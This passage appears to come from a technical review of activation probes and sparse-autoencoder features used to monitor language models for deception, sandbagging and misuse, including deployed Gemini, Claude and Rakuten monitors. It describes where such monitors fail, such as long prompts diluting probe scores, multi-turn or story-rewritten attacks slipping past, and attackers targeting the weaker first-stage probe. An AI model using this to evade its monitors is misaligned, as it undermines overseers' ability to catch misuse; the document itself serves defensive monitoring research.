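To rate the components without test labels, they showed GPT-5-mini the eight role-play examples that scored highest on each component and the eight that scored lowest. The model described how the two groups differed and rated from 1 to 10 how useful the component's direction would be for detecting deception elsewhere. It was told to give low scores to surface cues such as particular wording. No component scored above 6, and 19 scored 6 in both of two runs. The table shows the AUROC of probes trained on role-play data with each set of directions.

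| Directions the probe can use | Insider trading report | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| All of the activation | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| The language model's 19 components | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| Components found with test labels | 0.929 | 0.832 |

The language model's choice closed 78% of the gap between the first and last rows on the insider trading report, but only 25% on sandbagging. On the direct question about the trade, the ordinary probe already scored 0.874, which left too little room for improvement to compare methods.

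A probe restricted to the components with the largest weights in the role-play probe transferred no better than one that used the whole activation. Choosing the components with the largest weights in a probe trained on the test dataset worked for the insider trading report but gave a below-chance result on sandbagging. A direction may separate the test classes well, but the role-play data can still give it the wrong weight or even the wrong sign.

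I would be cautious about calling the result a single transferable set of directions. The search chose no component for both insider trading datasets, and it chose only five of the 100 for more than one dataset. GPT-5-mini gave three of those five its top score, which would happen about 5% of the time if it had given that score to 19 components at random. It gave the other two a 3. One of those two seemed to be about medical leave and project updates, yet the search chose it for two of the three datasets.

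The 19 selected components beat both the 19 with the most variance and the remaining 81, but Yoo and Skapars did not compare them with random sets of 19. Some of the gain might therefore come from using fewer directions and avoiding the few that dominate the role-play data. The experiment also covers only one model and one training dataset. It is still better evidence than the pruning experiment that selecting by description works. An operator could try the same approach with SAE features, which often already have descriptions.

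### Finding faults in the training data

Readable features can also help an operator find faults in the data before training the final monitor. Smith and colleagues examined the features that best separated HarmBench from Alpaca and found one that seemed to detect question marks. Alpaca contained questions, but the harmful prompts were all instructions, so a probe could have learned to treat questions as harmless. The team doubted they would have noticed the problem with dense probes alone.

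A dense probe trained on the corrected prompts also benefits, so the monitor doesn't have to be a sparse probe. Correcting the data may also work better than deleting one feature, because other features can carry the same shortcut. Since the fault is in the prompts, the SAE can come from a different model than the one being monitored. For example, an operator could check a dataset with Gemma 2 and its public SAEs, then train a probe on a larger model that has no public SAEs.

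Simpler methods can find the same faults. Kantamneni and colleagues studied a dataset of human and ChatGPT texts in which one SAE feature separated the two with an AUROC of 0.82, although it responded mostly to full stops and other punctuation. The ChatGPT texts more often ended with a full stop and the human texts with a space. They then ran an ordinary dense probe for the same task over more than 2.5 million tokens of general text, and the tokens with the highest average scores were also mostly punctuation. Counting question marks would have been enough to find the fault in Alpaca and HarmBench.

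They also found a feature active on ungrammatical sentences in CoLA, a dataset of sentences labelled for grammar. Many of these sentences had the label "grammatical", including "An example of these substances be tobacco." In a sample of 1,000 sentences, the majority vote of three language models differed from the label 25% of the time. Again, a dense probe trained on the faulty labels flagged many of the same errors.

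On the mislabelled sentences, the single feature agreed with the language models' corrected labels considerably more often than the dense probe did. This makes sense, because the SAE learned the feature without the faulty labels. But both had about the same accuracy on the whole test set, so the feature must have done worse on correctly labelled sentences. It is therefore more useful for finding doubtful labels than for replacing the dense probe.

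These comparisons don't settle whether dense probes are as good as SAE features at finding faults, because the researchers already knew what to look for when they tried the simpler methods. A fairer test would be to hide several faults in a dataset, then give one team SAE features and another only dense probes and word counts.

### Does the explanation describe the detector?

Rahman, whose benchmark favoured dense probes for detection, proposes using SAE features only for explanation. In this design, called InterpGuard, a dense probe with an AUROC of 0.957 on held-out jailbreak datasets checks every prompt. If it flags a prompt, the system runs the SAE and shows a reviewer the most active features with their Neuronpedia descriptions. This saves computation because, with a false positive rate of 0.1% and few harmful requests, the SAE runs on only about one prompt in a thousand.

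Rahman reports that 98% of harmful prompts have a safety-related feature among their ten most active. The project's public summary doesn't give the same figure for harmless prompts, where it would matter most for those the probe flags by mistake. A novelist's question about how burglars open locks would probably activate the "break-ins" feature strongly. If the probe flagged the question, the explanation would make the false alarm look justified.

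The explanation also doesn't use the probe's weights, so a probe for harmful requests and a probe for legal topics would get the same list of features for the same prompt, even if they flagged it for different reasons. The list describes the prompt and may be little help in explaining why the probe flagged it.

A more faithful explanation divides up the probe's own score. With $\mathbf{w}$ for the dense probe's weights, $f_j$ for the strength of feature $j$ and $\mathbf{d}_j$ for its direction, the score before adding the probe's constant is

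$$\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x} = \sum_j f_j\,(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{d}_j) + \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}} + \mathbf{w}\cdot(\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}})$$

The sum gives each feature's contribution, the second term is the same for every prompt, and the last term is the contribution from what the SAE failed to reconstruct. Suppose "break-ins" has a strength of 6 and a value of 0.1 for $\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{d}_j$, while "household tools" has a strength of 2 and a value of 0.9. InterpGuard would list "break-ins" first, even though "break-ins" adds 0.6 to the score and "household tools" adds 1.8.

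Tiwari and colleagues used this kind of decomposition on their truth probe. They gave each feature's contribution a multiplier between 0 and 1 and trained the multipliers to reproduce the probe's score, with an L1 penalty to keep the number of features small. Thirty features had a final multiplier above 0.5. Removing the top 16 changed the probe's score by about 40%, so even features chosen to match this probe left much of its score unexplained.

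The last term may be especially important for jailbreaks. If Rahman is right that dense probes do better because SAEs discard useful information, no SAE feature can explain that information. An operator could show the size of the last term beside each explanation, so reviewers know when the named features account for little of the score.

A sparse probe doesn't have this problem, because its score is exactly the sum of its features' contributions and a constant. A list of features ranked by contribution therefore always describes what the probe computed, even if some of the feature descriptions are wrong. With current SAEs, however, an operator who wants this complete account usually has to accept a weaker detector than one that can be only partly explained.

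### Known and unknown concepts

*Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025) argues that SAEs are better suited to discovering unknown concepts than to acting on known ones. In detection and steering, the researcher names the concept first, so many methods can use labelled examples or instructions directly. The SAE's copy of an activation also contains no more information than the original. In discovery, the researcher is trying to find the concept. For example, researchers have used SAE features to find out which topics and styles predict how much attention a news headline gets. In tasks like this, SAE features led to more statistically significant hypotheses than prompting a language model, topic models or counts of short phrases, and raters found the SAE-based hypotheses more helpful.

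Because features are unreliable, it matters whether researchers use them to find concepts or to run the monitor itself. Once an SAE has suggested a concept, researchers can label texts for it directly, test whether it predicts the outcome, and stop using the feature. A feature that misses half of its cases can still suggest the right concept, and researchers can reject a wrong one after testing it. In a monitor that relies on the feature itself, each miss can leave a harmful request undetected.

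This distinction fits much of the evidence on safety. Harmful intent is a known concept, and dense probes usually detect it better than sparse ones. The question-mark shortcut was unknown until someone looked at the features, as was the "toxic persona" that OpenAI's researchers found by comparing models before and after fine-tuning. SAEs have an advantage in generating hypotheses, but they have not yet shown one in finding faults in datasets, where the simpler methods of Kantamneni and colleagues also worked.

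Peng and colleagues acknowledge that some researchers consider acting on known concepts more important than discovering unknown ones, and that SAEs may still prove useful for acting on known concepts. Runtime monitoring mostly involves acting on known concepts, but discovery can provide new ones to monitor. For example, if an operator learned from SAE features that users had begun to disguise harmful requests as film scripts, the operator could label some of these requests, add harmless film scripts for comparison, and retrain a dense probe on both.

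## Which probes run in deployed systems, and what do sparse features add there?

Google and Anthropic run dense probes to catch misuse of their models. The Japanese internet company Rakuten runs a probe on SAE features, but that probe can use the whole dictionary. None of these systems relies on only a handful of features.

### Gemini and the million-token prompt

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes the research behind the probes Google now runs in public versions of Gemini. The probes screen for requests for help with cyberattacks, which are hard to tell apart from ordinary security work. In the experiments, the probes used raw activations from one middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash and classified only the user's input.

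The researchers trained the probes on 3,175 prompts, nearly all of them short. But Gemini accepts prompts of up to about a million tokens, such as a request with several code repositories attached. A linear probe that averages its scores over all tokens missed 14% of short attacks and 99% of long ones.

Averaging a probe's scores over all tokens dilutes the evidence in a long prompt. If a harmful request takes up 100 tokens of a 900,000-token prompt, and the probe scores each of those tokens at 5 and every other token at −1, the average is −0.999, almost the same as for a harmless prompt. Attention pooling, which learns how much weight to give each token, reduces this dilution but doesn't prevent it in long enough prompts. If each harmful token gets 400 times the weight of an ordinary one, the request has 98% of the total weight in a 1,000-token prompt but only 4% in the 900,000-token one.

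The remedy is to judge a prompt by its worst passage. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues at Anthropic, computed a moving average of the token scores and kept its highest value. Kramár's team later tested this method and two new designs. MultiMax computes several learned scores for each token, keeps the highest value of each score over the whole prompt, and adds these values up. The rolling attention probe computes an attention-weighted average in every window of ten tokens and keeps the highest average.

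| Monitor | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Multi-turn attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average | 99.1% | 0.5% | 63.3% |
| Linear, highest moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% | 5.4% |
| Attention | 87.9% | 0.0% | 35.9% |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% | 29.3% |
| MultiMax | 0.4% | 7.8% | 30.5% |
| Rolling attention | 3.0% | 1.2% | 26.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to classify the text | 6.1% | 0.7% | 13.5% |

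The moving average and MultiMax catch nearly all long attacks but flag too many harmless prompts. Max pooling causes the same problem for a sparse probe in long conversations. When MultiMax used 20 scores instead of 10, it flagged 82% of the long harmless prompts. Kramár and colleagues did not test SAE features, but their results are a good reason to test a max-pooled sparse probe on very long prompts before deploying it.

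Training the ordinary attention probe on long prompts worked about as well as the rolling design but cost 22 times as much. Neither approach solved the other problems. The rolling probe missed 26% of attacks in conversations that gradually turned malicious, and 42% of attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote as stories. The training data included only 41 multi-turn attacks, and the researchers conclude that a probe needs varied training data as well as a suitable design.

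The rolling probe also flagged 0.7% of ordinary short prompts, far too many for automatic blocking when harm is rare. The researchers therefore tested it with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which decides only the prompts that the probe scores between two thresholds. This combination cost about a fiftieth as much as Flash alone and made fewer errors, although the uncertainty ranges overlap. The paper gives the share of prompts passed to Flash as 8% in one place and about 3% in another.

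### Anthropic reads every layer

Anthropic's probe also checks the model's answers for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons while the model is still writing them. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a linear probe on the activations of all layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5.

During training, the probe's scores are averages over 16 consecutive tokens, so one odd token can't cause an alarm. The training loss also gives most weight to the passages the probe scores as most harmful. Each label covers a whole exchange, so without this weighting, training would penalise the probe for giving a low score to the harmless opening of a conversation that later turns harmful.

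A probe that read every layer of the earlier Claude Sonnet 4 let about 1.4% of attacks succeed on about 7,000 exchanges from people paid to attack the system. Probes on fewer layers did worse. A sparse probe would need an SAE for every layer to read as much of the model, and someone would have to check the features chosen from each.

When the probe's score is high enough, a classifier fine-tuned from the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 examines the exchange, and the final score is a weighted average of the probe's and classifier's scores. Anthropic ran this system in the background on a month of real traffic. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the classifier, and the full system would have refused 0.05% of traffic. The system used about a fortieth of the computing power of an earlier design that ran a classifier on all traffic.

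Attackers found one serious weakness in the newer system in about 198,000 attempts, and five in 569,000 attempts against a two-stage system without a probe. One success is too few to show that the newer system is harder to break.

Anthropic has since extended the approach to cyberattacks. Fortune (2026) reported in February that the company was deploying probes to flag cyber misuse in real time. According to SC Media, Claude Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards also first screen internal activations, and a classifier then makes the final decision on flagged traffic.

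### Rakuten's probe reads SAE features

The best-documented deployment of SAE features detects personal information rather than unsafe behavior. In *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten*, Goodfire and Rakuten describe a filter that finds names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses in messages to Rakuten's AI agents. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so it has a commercial interest in the result.

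The filter runs a separate copy of Llama 3.1 8B instead of reading activations from the model that answers the user. It passes the activations from one layer of that copy through an SAE with 32,768 features, then classifies each token with a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees. For privacy reasons, the team trained it on invented messages and then tested it on real ones.

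The team compared this SAE probe with probes on raw activations, two attention probes and a small language model, DeBERTa, fine-tuned for the task. The SAE probe found more of the personal data in real messages than any other probe, and Rakuten deployed it. DeBERTa matched the SAE probe at finding the exact boundaries of each item, and did better when covering half of an item was enough. Goodfire argues that probes are still easier to extend, because an operator can add a new one without retraining or running another model.

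This result is evidence that SAE features can help when training data differ from live data. Goodfire suggests several reasons for the unusual result, including the Japanese text, the smaller dictionary and the need to classify single tokens. On English text alone, the SAE probe did not beat the raw-activation probe.

The result provides little evidence about probes built on a handful of features, since the random forest can draw on all 32,768. Goodfire describes the features as very interpretable but reports no test of this. The task is also easier than catching misuse in one important respect, because customers who type their phone number are not usually trying to hide it.

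### What does a sparse probe cost to run?

A dense probe on an activation of 4,096 numbers needs 4,096 multiplications and about as many additions per token. A sparse probe has to compute its features first. If $\mathbf{e}_j$ is the encoder's row for feature $j$, $c_j$ its constant and $\sigma_j$ its threshold function, the score of a 20-feature probe on one token is

$$s = b + \sum_{j=1}^{20} w_j\,\sigma_j\left(\mathbf{e}_j\cdot\mathbf{x}+c_j\right)$$

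The 20 rows take 20 × 4,096 = 81,920 multiplications, and the weights take another 20. Without the threshold functions, the operator could add the weighted rows together in advance to get a single vector, which would be a dense probe. Because of the thresholds, the sparse probe needs about 20 times as many multiplications as a dense one.

| Computation | Multiplications per token |
|---|---|
| Dense probe, one layer | 4,096 |
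| Sparse probe, 20 features | 81,940 |
| Dense probe, 46 layers | 188,416 |
| Whole encoder, 32,768 features | 134 million |
| Whole encoder, 131,072 features | 537 million |
| Separate language model with 4 billion parameters | about 4 billion |

Llama 3.1 8B needs about 8 billion multiplications per token, so computing 20 features adds about 0.001% to that. This is too little to matter, and less than an all-layer dense probe would add.

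This saving depends on the type of SAE. A TopK SAE keeps only the $k$ features with the highest raw values on each token, so whether it keeps a feature depends on all the others. Suppose $k$ is 50 and the "break-ins" feature has a raw value of 2.0 on two tokens. If it ranks 40th on one and 60th on the other, its strength is 2.0 on the first and zero on the second. The monitor therefore has to compute every feature's raw value to find the rank.

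A fixed threshold removes this dependence, so each feature can be computed alone. The operator chooses a value, say 1.8, that leaves about $k$ features active on an average token. BatchTopK SAEs usually switch to such thresholds after training. Some feature strengths will differ from those under TopK, so the operator should refit the probe and reset its alarm threshold.

Goodfire kept a TopK rule at runtime, so its filter has to run the whole encoder, which adds about 1.7% to the cost of running Llama. The larger expense is Llama itself, which Rakuten runs only for the filter. Even so, Goodfire says the total is between 1/500 and 1/10 of the cost of using a large language model to do the same job with similar accuracy.

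### Passing doubtful cases on

In a staged monitor, a cheap check sees everything and a more expensive one sees only what the first passes on. If the checks cost $c_1$ and $c_2$ per request and the first passes on a share $f$, the average cost is

$$c = c_1 + f\,c_2$$

With a nearly free probe and Anthropic's 5.5%, the second check costs about an eighteenth of what it would cost on all traffic.

In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained dense probes on Llama 3.3 70B to recognise conversations that could lead to serious harm, such as requests for medical advice. On six datasets unlike the training data, the probes had an average AUROC above 0.91 and used about a millionth of the compute needed to monitor with a language model. But at a 1% false positive rate, the best probe caught only 43% of high-stakes cases and the best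 language model caught 55%, so neither is good enough alone if every alarm interrupts a user.

The probe passed its most doubtful cases to a language model, and the final score for those cases was the average of the two monitors' scores. This combination beat either monitor alone for every language model except the strongest, which it only matched, though with less compute. Even a language model weaker than the probe improved the result, which suggests that the two make different mistakes.

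McKenzie and colleagues defined doubtful cases as those with scores closest to the median. This suits their test sets, in which half the cases were high-stakes. But nearly all real traffic is harmless, so requests near the median are ordinary ones, and this rule would waste the second check on them. Anthropic's rule of sending everything above a low threshold to a second check fits rare harms better.

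The second check can't catch a harmful request that the first check doesn't pass on. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues warn that an attacker may only have to get the weaker first check to score a request as safe with high confidence. A staged system that does well on old attacks can therefore still fail against someone who targets the probe.

A probe can also have stages of its own. The truncated polynomial classifier of Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, starts with an ordinary linear score and adds terms of increasing degree:

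$$s_n = w_0 + \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{z} + \sum_{k=2}^{n}\sum_{r=1}^{R}\lambda_{kr}\left(\mathbf{u}_{kr}\cdot\mathbf{z}\right)^k$$

Here $\mathbf{z}$ is the average activation over the prompt, and training sets the numbers $\lambda_{kr}$ and vectors $\mathbf{u}_{kr}$ one degree at a time, leaving the earlier terms fixed. At runtime, the monitor stops as soon as the estimated probability of harm is close enough to 0 or 1, so it computes the higher terms only for ambiguous prompts. Each of these terms takes 64 dot products in the main experiments.

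Using five degrees raised F1 slightly on a set of harmful and harmless prompts, from 88.0 to 88.9 for Gemma 3 27B and by 0.04 to 1.4 points for three other models.

The squared term shows how much each pair of coordinates contributes, but these contributions are hard to use. For a request for instructions to build a nuclear bomb, the total score was 18.11, and the largest contributions from single pairs were about 0.005. Oldfield and colleagues suggest using SAE features instead, but have not tested this. Twenty features have only 190 pairs, so a person could read them all, and a pair such as "break-ins" with "asking for instructions" can mean more than either feature alone.

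### Where could a sparse probe fit?

A sparse probe could provide a second check, but this helps only if it catches harmful requests that the main monitor misses. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues found that their dense probe and a separate text classifier agreed less than two text classifiers did, and combining them let through fewer attacks. A sparse probe and a dense probe on the same layer use the same activations, so their errors are likely to overlap more than those of a dense probe and a text classifier.

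A fair test of adding a sparse probe compares it with lowering the dense probe's threshold. Suppose adding the sparse probe catches 5 more harmful requests but raises 500 more false alarms. If lowering the dense probe's threshold catches 8 more with the same number of extra false alarms, the sparse probe isn't worth adding.

A sparse probe could also provide an audit trail. With max pooling, the monitor can store 20 feature strengths for each alarm and the token on which each was highest. If the operator later finds that one feature is a shortcut, these records show which past alarms involved it. Like InterpGuard's lists, these records don't explain a dense probe's decision. The operator would still need the raw activations to test a new dense probe on old cases.

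The least demanding role for sparse features is triage, where they label requests that another monitor has already flagged. McKenzie and colleagues' probe flagged a harmless question about collecting a food delivery through emergency exit doors, apparently because of the word "emergency". A label showing that only an "emergencies" feature was active could help a reviewer dismiss such an alarm quickly. If the label is wrong, the request goes to the wrong queue or waits longer for review, but it stays flagged.

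Such labels would be useful where an operator blocks some harmless requests on purpose. Anthropic does this with Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers, accepting more false alarms to miss fewer dangerous requests. Features for malware or log analysis could help reviewers sort the blocked requests by topic. Reviewers could not use them to settle the hardest cases, such as penetration testing, in which a security professional attacks a system with its owner's permission. Whether an attack is legitimate depends on who is carrying it out and under what authority, and the prompt may contain no reliable evidence of either.
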